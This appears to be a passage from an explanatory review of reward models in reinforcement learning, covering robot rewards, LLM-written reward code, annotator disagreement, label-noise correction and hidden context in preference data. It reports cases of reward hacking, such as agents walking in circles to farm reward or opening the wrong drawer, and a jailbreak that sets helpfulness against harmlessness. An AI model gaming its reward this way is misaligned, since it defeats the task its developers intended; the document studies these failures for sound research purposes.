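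This worst-case argument does not predict the loss in any particular game. Huang and colleagues also concede that their tasks, which have long chains of steps and few ordinary rewards, may exaggerate the harm of false positives. Rewarding a partly correct attempt can sometimes help an agent explore.

### BiMI: fewer and rarer rewards

One remedy, BiMI (short for binary mutual information), accepts more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives. It starts with a calibration set of recordings that match their instructions, computes a similarity score for each pair, and picks a threshold, q, that at least 90% of correct pairs should pass. Any behaviour that scores below q gets no reward. Because the calibration set contains only correct pairs, the 90% guarantee limits how many successes go unrewarded. The number of failures that get rewarded still depends on how well the reward model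 distinguishes them from successes.

When behaviour passes the threshold, the program gives a single reward and moves on to the next instruction. The older versions added reward at every step until they reached the cap, so an agent could earn reward repeatedly from the same mistake.

Finally, BiMI discounts signals that fire too often. For each instruction l, the program looks at the previous round of training and computes p(l), the share of time steps at which the agent's behaviour passed the threshold. With p for the current similarity score, the reward is

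reward = max(1[p ≥ q] − p(l), 0)

The term 1[p ≥ q] equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. If the score for "grab the key" reached the threshold on 2% of steps, the reward the next time it does is 0.98. If the score for "climb the ladder" reached it on 60% of steps, probably because the reward model misclassifies other behaviour as climbing, the reward is only 0.4.

The scores below are for Pixl2R. They combine the success rates on the separate steps, and they are comparable only within a column.

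| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Original instruction reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With threshold and single reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| With full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| With full BiMI and curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

With Pixl2R, full BiMI improved on the original reward by 14% in Montezuma's Revenge and tripled the score in Minigrid, but lost 15% in Crafter. With ELLM-, it gained 4% in Montezuma's Revenge and 74% in Minigrid, but lost 12% in Crafter. The average gains that Huang and colleagues report, 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-, so come mostly from Minigrid. BiMI alone did not beat curiosity alone in any of the games. Combining the two worked best in Montezuma's Revenge, where the score was about 50% higher than with curiosity alone. In that game,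 the rare instruction rewards guided the agent, and curiosity kept it exploring between them.

The loss in Crafter came from the discount. A player must drink water repeatedly to survive, and BiMI's discount reduced the reward for this necessary repetition as if the signal were faulty. The instructions were also a problem because they gave a fixed route to mining a diamond and omitted what to do when a zombie attacks. Even with BiMI and curiosity combined, agents did worse than those with no added reward, and a better similarity score would not have supplied the missing instruction. Similarly, in Montezuma's Revenge, curiosity-driven agents discovered a direct jump to a rope, while agents with a perfect instruction reward took the longer route in the walkthrough.

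Huang and colleagues left tests of ambiguous and conditional instructions to later work. BiMI uses a stricter standard for what counts as a match. If a user says "take the pill" and there are two on the table, a stricter standard doesn't show which one the user meant, though a demonstration might.

### Asking a model whether the robot succeeded

CLIP dates from 2021, and robotics researchers now tend to use larger vision-language models that can answer questions about videos. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used one to choose training examples for a robot arm that stacked blocks, opened books, wiped a whiteboard, scooped snacks and drew circles. The reward model takes 16 video frames and a question asking whether the robot completed the instruction. It had already been trained on real attempts that people had marked as successes or failures.

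The model's yes-or-no answers still approved too many failures. On 40 attempts that Guo and colleagues labelled by hand, it approved 8 of the 18 failures and rejected 7 of the 22 successes. They therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8, which let through substantially fewer failures. This cutoff makes the same trade-off as BiMI's threshold, and it can be raised or lowered to make the reward more or less strict.

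The robot's average success rate rose from 46% to 87% over two rounds of training. A version that learned only from successful real attempts reached 75%. The extra gain came from attempts that a second model generated as video and the reward model then approved. When trained only on expert demonstrations, this video model showed 11 of 20 failed interactions as successes. Adding the robot's real failures to its training reduced this to 1 of 20. Guo and colleagues did not train a robot without the 0.8 threshold, so its contribution is unclear. Their policy also had few chances to exploit the reward model, because it only copied approved attempts and was trained for only two rounds.

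Errors in the reward matter more in reinforcement learning, because the agent is trained to maximize that reward. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supply a robot's reward, they fail mainly through reward hacking. In an assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward from a vision-language model kept rising, but the agent never completed the task. Even Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which was built for robotics, makes scoring errors. In *RoboReward* (2026), it gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and 2 out of 5 to one that had pulled a drawer open as asked.

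Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, found that rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning can switch a reward model's verdict on identical robot behaviour from failure to success. For such a model, the choice between two equally clear phrasings adds noise to the reward that doesn't come from human raters.

### The wrong drawer

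Current systems make mistakes that closely resemble the confusion between red and blue pills. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward from Robometer, a 2026 model that estimates from camera images whether a robot has succeeded. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator, which reported whether the middle drawer was open, training raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

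A developer could easily miss this, because success was going up and Robometer looked accurate. Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained robot, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most of those failures, the robot achieved very little. When the failure was opening a wrong drawer, the figure dropped to 54%, close to chance, so Robometer could detect that the robot had opened a drawer but not whether it was the one named in the instruction. Even when the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

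The KL-penalty formula, which weights each attempt by e^(reward/τ), explains why successes and wrong drawers both became more common. When τ is large, this weight is close to 1 + reward/τ, so an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average and wrong drawers 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Wrong drawers scored slightly lower than successes but still well above average, so both outcomes gained at the expense of attempts that did nothing.

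Developers can use the same rule to check a reward before training. They run the starting policy, label its attempts, and see whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues applied this check in nine studies, seven of them before training, and it was right each time. In a block-stacking task with three arrangements, it identified the only one in which the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube. Training in that arrangement raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%.

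Raising the success threshold would not have solved the problem. *Robometer* recommends ending an attempt once its estimated chance of success exceeds 0.6. On the drawer task, 89% of wrong-drawer attempts passed this test, compared with 73% of successes. A confidence threshold like the one in *VLAW* removes only doubtful approvals, so failures that the model confidently scores as successes still pass.

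Luo and colleagues instead changed the images given to the reward model. After each attempt, their program copies the simulator's state, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and redraws the images. If the robot opened the wrong drawer, the new images show that drawer as it was at the start. Such attempts score 0.19 on average. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's own report. On a real robot arm, policies trained in simulation on the ordinary Robometer score opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.8% for policies trained on scores from the redrawn images.

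The repair works only if training is in a simulator and the instruction identifies one object. With "open the drawer", the program could not determine which drawers to put back.

### Reward code written from a description

A language model can also turn a task description into a short program that calculates the reward. The program reads facts such as the agent's position directly from the simulator, so it mixes up two drawers only if there is a mistake in the code. People can also inspect the code. But a program can measure exactly what it was written to measure and still reward the wrong behaviour.

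Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward programs for nine Minigrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks. In DoorKey, one of the Minigrid tasks, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. Without any added reward, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time. With reward programs written in one attempt, they succeeded 58.3% of the time on average, but results varied widely between programs. One program gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so 50 steps in any direction earned a full point. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of games. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The other common failure was an error in how the program handled the interface, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for the agent's actions.

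They repair the reward by debugging its code. An agent trains with the reward in a trial run of 500 games, and a script compares the average reward with the success rate. The script warns of possible reward hacking if the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. It also warns if the reward seems too weak to guide the agent. The language model is then given the warnings, the results and its old code, and it can rewrite the code up to three times. Success rose to 97.6% on DoorKey and from 31.2% to 86.7% on KeyCorridor, another task with keys and doors.

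Much of this improvement seems to have come from better instructions to the language model. When the model received only the numerical results of the trial, success was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Success rose to 87.6% and 70.7% when it also received a fixed list of common mistakes, without a diagnosis of its own program.

Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison, in which three language models received that list and a full description of the interface from the start. On both tasks, they compared each first program with its revised version. Revision changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With the full description, no program used an invalid action or an undocumented field, so the earlier misreadings of the interface had come from an underspecified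 prompt.

The reward-hacking warning also raised false alarms. An agent that is learning well can have a high reward and few successes early on. In a small test with three runs per task, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% when Wang and colleagues switched the warning off. Two other tasks, in which a simulated body learns to run or hop, have no success condition, so the recorded success rate was always zero. The script wrongly reported reward hacking in every round of these tasks, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

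A trial run can also mislead because a weak policy may never reach the situations in which a good reward differs from a bad one. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats generated rewards as hypotheses and tests them at several points in training. Each time, it copies the current policy, trains each copy briefly on a different reward, and measures which copy does best at the task. In a simulated robot-arm task called FrankaCabinet, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a reward for rough progress, while later ones consistently favoured a reward closer to the real goal.

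This suggested starting with the rough reward and switching once. With rewards designed by hand, that schedule reached a peak success score of 0.389 and ended at 0.163, while training on the goal-like reward throughout peaked at 0.215 and ended at 0.022. The extra computing used for the comparisons explained some of the difference in peak score. When Wu and colleagues gave the same amount of computing to training on the goal-like reward alone, its peak rose to 0.339, but its final score was still 0.019. Programs that kept choosing a new reward during training peaked at 0.113 or less.

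When a language model wrote the rewards, the benefit of switching depended on the set of candidates. Switching raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. Results varied considerably between runs, and everything tried in a second robot task failed, so the methods could not be compared there. Like the debugging loop of Wang and colleagues, the procedure also needs a measure of task success independent of the candidate rewards.

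## Annotators who read the same request differently

People who judge chatbot answers often disagree, whereas anyone who watched a robot open the wrong drawer would agree that it had failed. Developers usually settle these disagreements by majority vote before they train a reward model. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes to find out why people had disagreed.

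Zhang and colleagues used two datasets, with prompts mostly from real chatbot users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators compared each pair and either called it a tie or marked one answer as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the samples with high disagreement.

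In 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. These shares alone don't prove that annotators read the prompts differently. If each of four annotators picked the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, about 34% of pairs would have a split vote. Random mistakes are less likely to explain significant preferences in opposite directions, which occurred in 74 of 500 MultiPref test pairs and 69 of 576 from HelpSteer2.

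### Ten reasons to disagree

Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they could apply the list consistently. More than one cause can apply to a pair, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | What it means to "pretend" to be a server | 20% | 22% |
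| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical to be about Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
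| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to reject a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | Two doubtful algorithms for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

In an example from HelpSteer2, a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer spoke in character and described itself as robust and scalable. The other printed the line PostgreSQL shows when it is ready for a command and asked what to do next. Someone who wanted role play would choose the self-description, while someone who wanted to practise database commands would find it useless. Both would have read the prompt correctly, and neither would change their vote after thinking it over, so their disagreement isn't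 label noise in the strict sense.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste or interpretation influenced over 75% of the disagreements. That figure depends on their judgement of the causes, and the three labellers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Differences in length are also easy to see, so the labellers may have attributed a split to length when it came from a careless vote. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that other votes may not reflect any settled opinion. Still, the errors category covers only 14% and 24% of the disagreements in the two datasets, and even there the mistake was in the answer, which some annotators missed or minded less than others.

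### Firm scores for disputed answers

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar scores when people are divided between them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They trained one version on the majority vote for each pair of answers and another on every individual vote. The table shows the average probability of winning that each model gave to the answer it scored higher, where 50% would be a tie.

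| How annotators voted | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverged, with significant preferences both ways | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

On MultiPref, the majority-trained model was slightly more confident about disputed pairs than about agreed ones. When four annotators contradict one another, at most three of them (75%) can prefer the same answer, so the model's average confidence of 79.8% on disputed pairs was too high even if it always sided with the majority. On HelpSteer2, the models were only three or four percentage points less confident about disputed pairs than about agreed ones.

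Training on every vote, rather than on the majority label, preserves the difference between a three-to-one vote and a unanimous one, but it didn't solve the problem. It lowered the model's confidence by roughly as much on agreed pairs as on disputed ones. To shrink the reward gap only on disputed pairs, the model would have had to learn to predict from the text which pairs would divide annotators.

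### What a policy could gain from false confidence

An average confidence of 79.8% corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4. Suppose a reward model scores the server's self-description 1.4 points higher than the command line, and the starting policy is equally likely to write either. Under a KL penalty with τ = 0.25, training multiplies the odds of the self-description by e^(1.4/0.25), or about 270, so the policy would almost never offer the command line. If the reward model had scored the two equally, the policy would have kept producing both.

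For the people who wanted a database to practise on, the proxy reward has gone up while the true reward has gone down. The same confidence also makes it easy to raise the score with style, since extra paragraphs may earn as much as correcting a mistake that everyone would have noticed. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) similarly argues, without measuring the effect, that averaging contradictory judgements creates spurious patterns in the reward, which policies then learn to exploit. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models but did not train a policy on any of them.

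With a widely used judging prompt, a language model acting as judge declared a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When a prompt was underspecified, the judge gave answers that covered several readings an average of 8.48 out of 10, and answers that asked the user what they meant an average of 6.94. In a small sample from WildBench, a set of test prompts from real users, the answer that asked for clarification lost in five cases out of six. A policy trained on scores like these would learn not to ask for clarification, even when asking would serve the user best.

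### Predicting a spread instead of one score

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the reward for an answer follows a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and both depend on the text. When the model compares answers A and B, it looks at the difference between a reward drawn for A and a reward drawn for B:

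- between −0.5 and 0.5, the annotator calls a tie
- from 0.5 to 1.5, the annotator slightly prefers A
- above 1.5, the annotator significantly prefers A

The same cut-offs apply in reverse for B. Training adjusts the means and deviations until the predicted share of each verdict matches its share of the actual votes.

Suppose A's mean is 1 point above B's. If σ is 0.5 for both answers and the two rewards are independent, the model predicts that 76% of people will prefer A and 2% will prefer B. If σ is 2 for both, it predicts 57% for A and 30% for B, with 19% significantly preferring B. An ordinary reward model that gives A one more point than B can't tell these two situations apart. To flag disputed pairs, Zhang and colleagues compute

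|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

where λ is a weight tuned on separate data. A low value means the spread is large compared with the gap between the means.

They measured success with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Here, AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing would score 0.5. For the Bradley-Terry models, they took a small reward gap as the sign of a dispute. A second distributional model, for HelpSteer2 only, predicts the share of annotators who will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. An answer counts as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely.

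| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Share of each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. Part of that gain is due to a low baseline, since the ordinary models did worse than guessing. With an AUROC of 0.615 or 0.648, the model still gets more than a third of such comparisons wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the flagged pairs from training or treating them separately, but they didn't test how either would affect a policy.

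The strength of each vote turned out to be important. An earlier method also predicted a mean and a spread, but it ignored ties and did not distinguish slight preferences from significant ones. Its accuracy on MultiPref was 53.3%, barely above chance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a result that may explain part of this. If the only data are choices between two answers, the chance of choosing A depends on

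(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

and doubling every mean and every deviation leaves that ratio unchanged. The votes therefore can't determine how large the spread is. Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for each answer, one for whether it clears a low standard of quality and one for whether it clears a high one. Put the low standard at 0 and the high one at 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the low standard and a 50% chance of clearing the high one, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1.

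They report better results than other reward models on four datasets with split votes, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling. This is some evidence that modelling the spread helps a policy. However, the extra labels came from other reward models or from language-model judges, so the reward model could still learn the judge's preference for one kind of answer.

A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it fits the server prompt poorly, where one camp might give the command line a 5 and the other a 1. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that can predict score distributions with several peaks. On HelpSteer2's individual ratings, the model predicted multiple peaks more often when annotators disagreed more strongly.

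### CleanRM: disagreement as error

Other researchers regard disagreement as a fault in the data that training should correct. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, assume that each answer has one true label, r\*, which is 1 if the answer is good and 0 if it is bad. Annotators or users supply an observed label, r, such as a like, and it is sometimes wrong. Two flip rates describe how often:

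μ(x) = P(r = 0 | r\* = 1, x)

ν(x) = P(r = 1 | r\* = 0, x)

Here μ(x) is the chance that a good answer gets a bad label, and ν(x) is the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. This μ is not the mean reward above. Both rates depend on x, the prompt and answer together, whereas many older methods use a single rate for a whole dataset. Researchers also often test reward models by flipping a uniform share of labels, such as 25%. Pan and colleagues object that people seldom mislabel an answer that ignores an explicit instruction, but often disagree about an answer that trades one virtue for another.

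Training normally minimises a loss, a penalty for predicting the wrong label. Write ℓ₁ for the loss if the label is 1 and ℓ₀ for the loss if it is 0. CleanRM replaces them with

corrected loss for r = 1: [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

corrected loss for r = 0: [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

These are the solutions to two equations that set the average corrected loss equal to ℓ₁ for a good answer and ℓ₀ for a bad one.

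A small example shows that the corrected losses average to the losses under correct labels. Let μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, and suppose the reward model gives an answer a fairly high score, so that ℓ₁ = 0.2 and ℓ₀ = 1.6. The corrected losses are (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.6) / 0.7 = −0.2 for a good label and (0.8 × 1.6 − 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.7 = 1.8 for a bad one. If the answer is good, 80% of its labels are good, and the average is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.2, which is ℓ₁. If it is bad, 10% of its labels are good, and the average is 0.1 × (−0.2) + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.6, which is ℓ₀. Without the correction, the average loss for a good answer would be 0.48, because the wrong labels penalise the model for scoring it highly.

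The correction is exact only if the flip rates are exact, and they can't be worked out from noisy labels alone. If 70% of users like an answer, it may be a good answer that 30% misjudged or a bad one that 70% misjudged. Pan and colleagues therefore set aside a few labels to treat as clean, 5% of the training data in their experiments. A small network estimates μ(x) and ν(x), and the program uses these estimates to infer a likely true label from each noisy one. It then adjusts the network until the recovered labels and their texts resemble the clean set as closely as possible. It measures resemblance by how much change is needed to turn one set into the other, where matching unlike texts or unlike labels counts as more change.

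To test CleanRM, Pan and colleagues reduced the ratings in three public datasets to good or bad, treated these labels as clean, and flipped some of them at rates that varied from example to example. On HelpSteer, an earlier relative of HelpSteer2, an uncorrected reward model had an R² of −0.187, meaning its predictions were worse than giving every answer the average score. CleanRM reached 0.343, and the best rival method reached 0.291. When they replaced the separate flip rates with one rate for all examples, R² fell to 0.100, so estimating the noise example by example accounts for much of the gain. CleanRM also had the highest R² on the other two datasets, though some rivals had a smaller average absolute error on all three.

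They then trained two policies with reinforcement learning on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful content, and tested them with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The language model DeepSeek-V4 Flash judged each reply safe or unsafe, and the best possible score is 1.

| Policy and test | Uncorrected reward | TrainRef, the best rival | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
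| Qwen3-8B, FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

So correcting the labels did affect the policy's behaviour. The test is weaker evidence about reward hacking, because training lasted only 20 updates, which Pan and colleagues chose partly to avoid overoptimization. The judge also counted any refusal as safe, so a policy that had become reluctant to answer anything would have scored well. Pan and colleagues created the noise by flipping labels, so every disputed label in the experiment had a right answer.

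### One true preference, or several

*CleanRM* and *Diverging Preferences* interpret disagreement between annotators differently. *CleanRM* uses two requests to illustrate how noise varies. In the first, the user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM, and one of the answers says 2 PM. In the second, one answer offers practical help and the other offers reassurance. *CleanRM* notes that neither quality always matters more, but then supposes that the true preference favours practical help, which makes a vote for reassurance an error. *Diverging Preferences* would count the same vote as a different view of what a good answer is.

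The choice changes the reward. Suppose 40% of users like the reassuring answer. An uncorrected reward model, given enough data, predicts a 40% chance of approval. If the people who supply the clean labels mark the answer as bad, CleanRM treats all of the likes as false, with ν = 0.4, and training pushes the prediction towards zero. If they mark it as good, CleanRM treats the other 60% of labels as false, and training pushes the prediction towards 100%. Either way, the reward no longer reflects the division among users and instead applies a few trusted labellers' reading to everyone.

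Sometimes that is what a developer wants. If a company has a definite policy on medical advice, for example, and annotators misread it, a small set of labels by the people who wrote the policy can correct the annotators' much larger set. The method suits the server prompt poorly, because no expert can know which of two sensible things the user meant. It also becomes unstable as the labels become less informative. With μ = ν = 0.45 and the same losses as before, a single label contributes either −6.1 or 7.9, and at 0.5 the formula divides by zero.

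A milder view is that people split when two answers are about equally good. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, separate mislabelled data, where every label has the same chance of being flipped, from uncertain data, where

P(A preferred to B) = logistic((r\*_A − r\*_B) / ω)

and a larger ω brings every vote closer to a coin toss. Close pairs then produce the most disagreement, so the noise varies by example, but there is still only one true reward r\*. This probably describes many of the pairs on which annotators had slight preferences. It doesn't explain well why people would significantly prefer opposite answers, since two answers of nearly equal quality should leave most of them indifferent.

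Methods that look for unreliable labels or annotators can mistake a minority reading for carelessness. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) shows why developers want such methods: in simulated reinforcement learning, training with a clean reward model raised a policy's gold score, while training with a noisy one made the policy worse. Its remedy is to filter out suspect comparisons, which tend to have a high training loss and which the reward model predicts badly. But if most annotators wanted the self-description, a vote for the command line would also have a high loss.

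In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) rate each annotator by how often their votes match an inferred true preference, and give less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. They say the inferred preference is a statistical summary and need not be the one correct answer, but an annotator who consistently prefers short answers in a group that likes long ones will still be rated unreliable. The reduced weight only partly helps, because under their formula an evenly split pair still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one and still pushes the policy towards one side.

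## One reward model trained on two criteria

The annotators who disagreed about the PostgreSQL prompt had all answered the same question, but the raters for HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot conversations from the AI company Anthropic, had not. Each conversation ends with two possible replies. Some raters were asked to choose the more helpful and honest reply, and others the less harmful one. A developer who pools their choices trains the reward model on the replies and the choices, but not on which question each rater was answering.

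Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context: anything that influenced the feedback but that the reward model does not see. They write the value of an option as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context. In HH-RLHF, z is the criterion. In other datasets it might be the rater's identity, the day of the week or a lapse of attention. For any given z, the rater picks the option with the higher value and tosses a coin if the two are equal. The data then show only

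p(a, b) = share of cases z in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), counting ties as half

This share records how often a beats b. It doesn't record by how much.

### What the reward model learns from pooled votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others:

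BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ_b p(a, b)

Here n is the number of options, and the sum includes a tie between a and itself, which adds one half. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any option any score.

At the end of training, each option's predicted number of wins under the Bradley-Terry formula equals its actual number. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it must have had more wins.

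Suppose 80% of people value option A at 1 and option B at 0, while the other 20% value A at 0 and B at 10.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to 80% of people | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 20% of people | 0 | 10 |
| Average value | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Share of votes | 80% | 20% |
| Borda count | 0.65 | 0.35 |

A's Borda count is (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65, and B's is (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35. The reward model therefore scores A higher than B by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the starting policy offers A and B equally often, the average value to people is 1.4. Training with a KL penalty (τ = 0.25) raises the share of A to 99.6%, and the average value falls to 0.8. If average value is the true reward, this is reward hacking, even though every rater voted carefully and honestly.

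Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns from their votes to mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

A developer can't tell from comparisons alone when this has happened. If B were worth 2 to the minority instead of 10, its average value would be 0.4 and A would be the better choice, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank options by average value. They also point out that giving extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so a developer may sometimes want a rule that limits their influence.

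Plain noise is less of a problem. If raters' judgements vary randomly and independently, with the same distribution for every option, ranking by Borda count generally agrees with ranking by average value. The two rankings can disagree when hidden context affects some options more than others.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume less predictable raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula. People who care little then often vote for the option they value less, so the votes carry some information about strength of feeling. In the example above, A would still win, but its share of the vote would drop from 80% to about 58%. Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by dividing the best achievable average value by the average value a method delivers. All values lie between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably raters choose the option they value more.

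For large β, the worst-case ratio for standard RLHF is at least about β. When the policy must stay within a set KL divergence of its starting point, the ratio can grow exponentially with β, so the usual restraint on reward hacking can make this failure worse. An alternative, Nash learning, looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote. Its worst-case ratio is about β/2, the best any method can guarantee when each rater supplies one comparison. But Nash learning would still choose A in the example, because A wins the vote.

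### Why a rater might misreport

With only two options, a rater can do no better than vote honestly, but with a third, a rater can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Counting wins over all pairs gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model would put red first even though three of the five prefer blue to red.

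Now suppose that two of blue's supporters falsely say they prefer green to red, blue's main rival. Blue still has 6 wins and red drops to 5, so their favourite comes first. They have also raised green from 2 wins to 4, so a reward model trained on their votes would overrate green, which is nobody's first choice.

Economists have long known that the Borda count rewards this tactic in elections, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have the same incentive. The incentive remains even when a method protects the worst-off rater. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines MaxMin-RLHF, which picks the policy whose least satisfied rater does best. In its example, one rater gets a benefit of 0.5 from a first policy and 0.75 from a second, while another rater gets 0.5 and 0.375. The method picks the first policy. If the first rater votes as though that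 policy were worthless, the method switches to the second, and that rater's benefit rises to 0.75. These results show that raters can benefit from lying, but they don't measure how often paid raters, who may never learn what their votes did, lie in practice.

### How a jailbreak exploits the mixture

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot give an answer it should refuse. Many jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. In one example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the user asks for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. One reply declines, and the other begins the article. A rater judging helpfulness would tend to choose the article, while a rater judging harmlessness would choose the refusal. A reward model trained on both kinds of choice has to give each reply a single score, and it may score the article higher.

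To test this, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models based on Meta's Llama-2-7B. They first used the original HH-RLHF labels, but the criterion wasn't hidden because it could be predicted from the prompt. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human raters, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with those raters.

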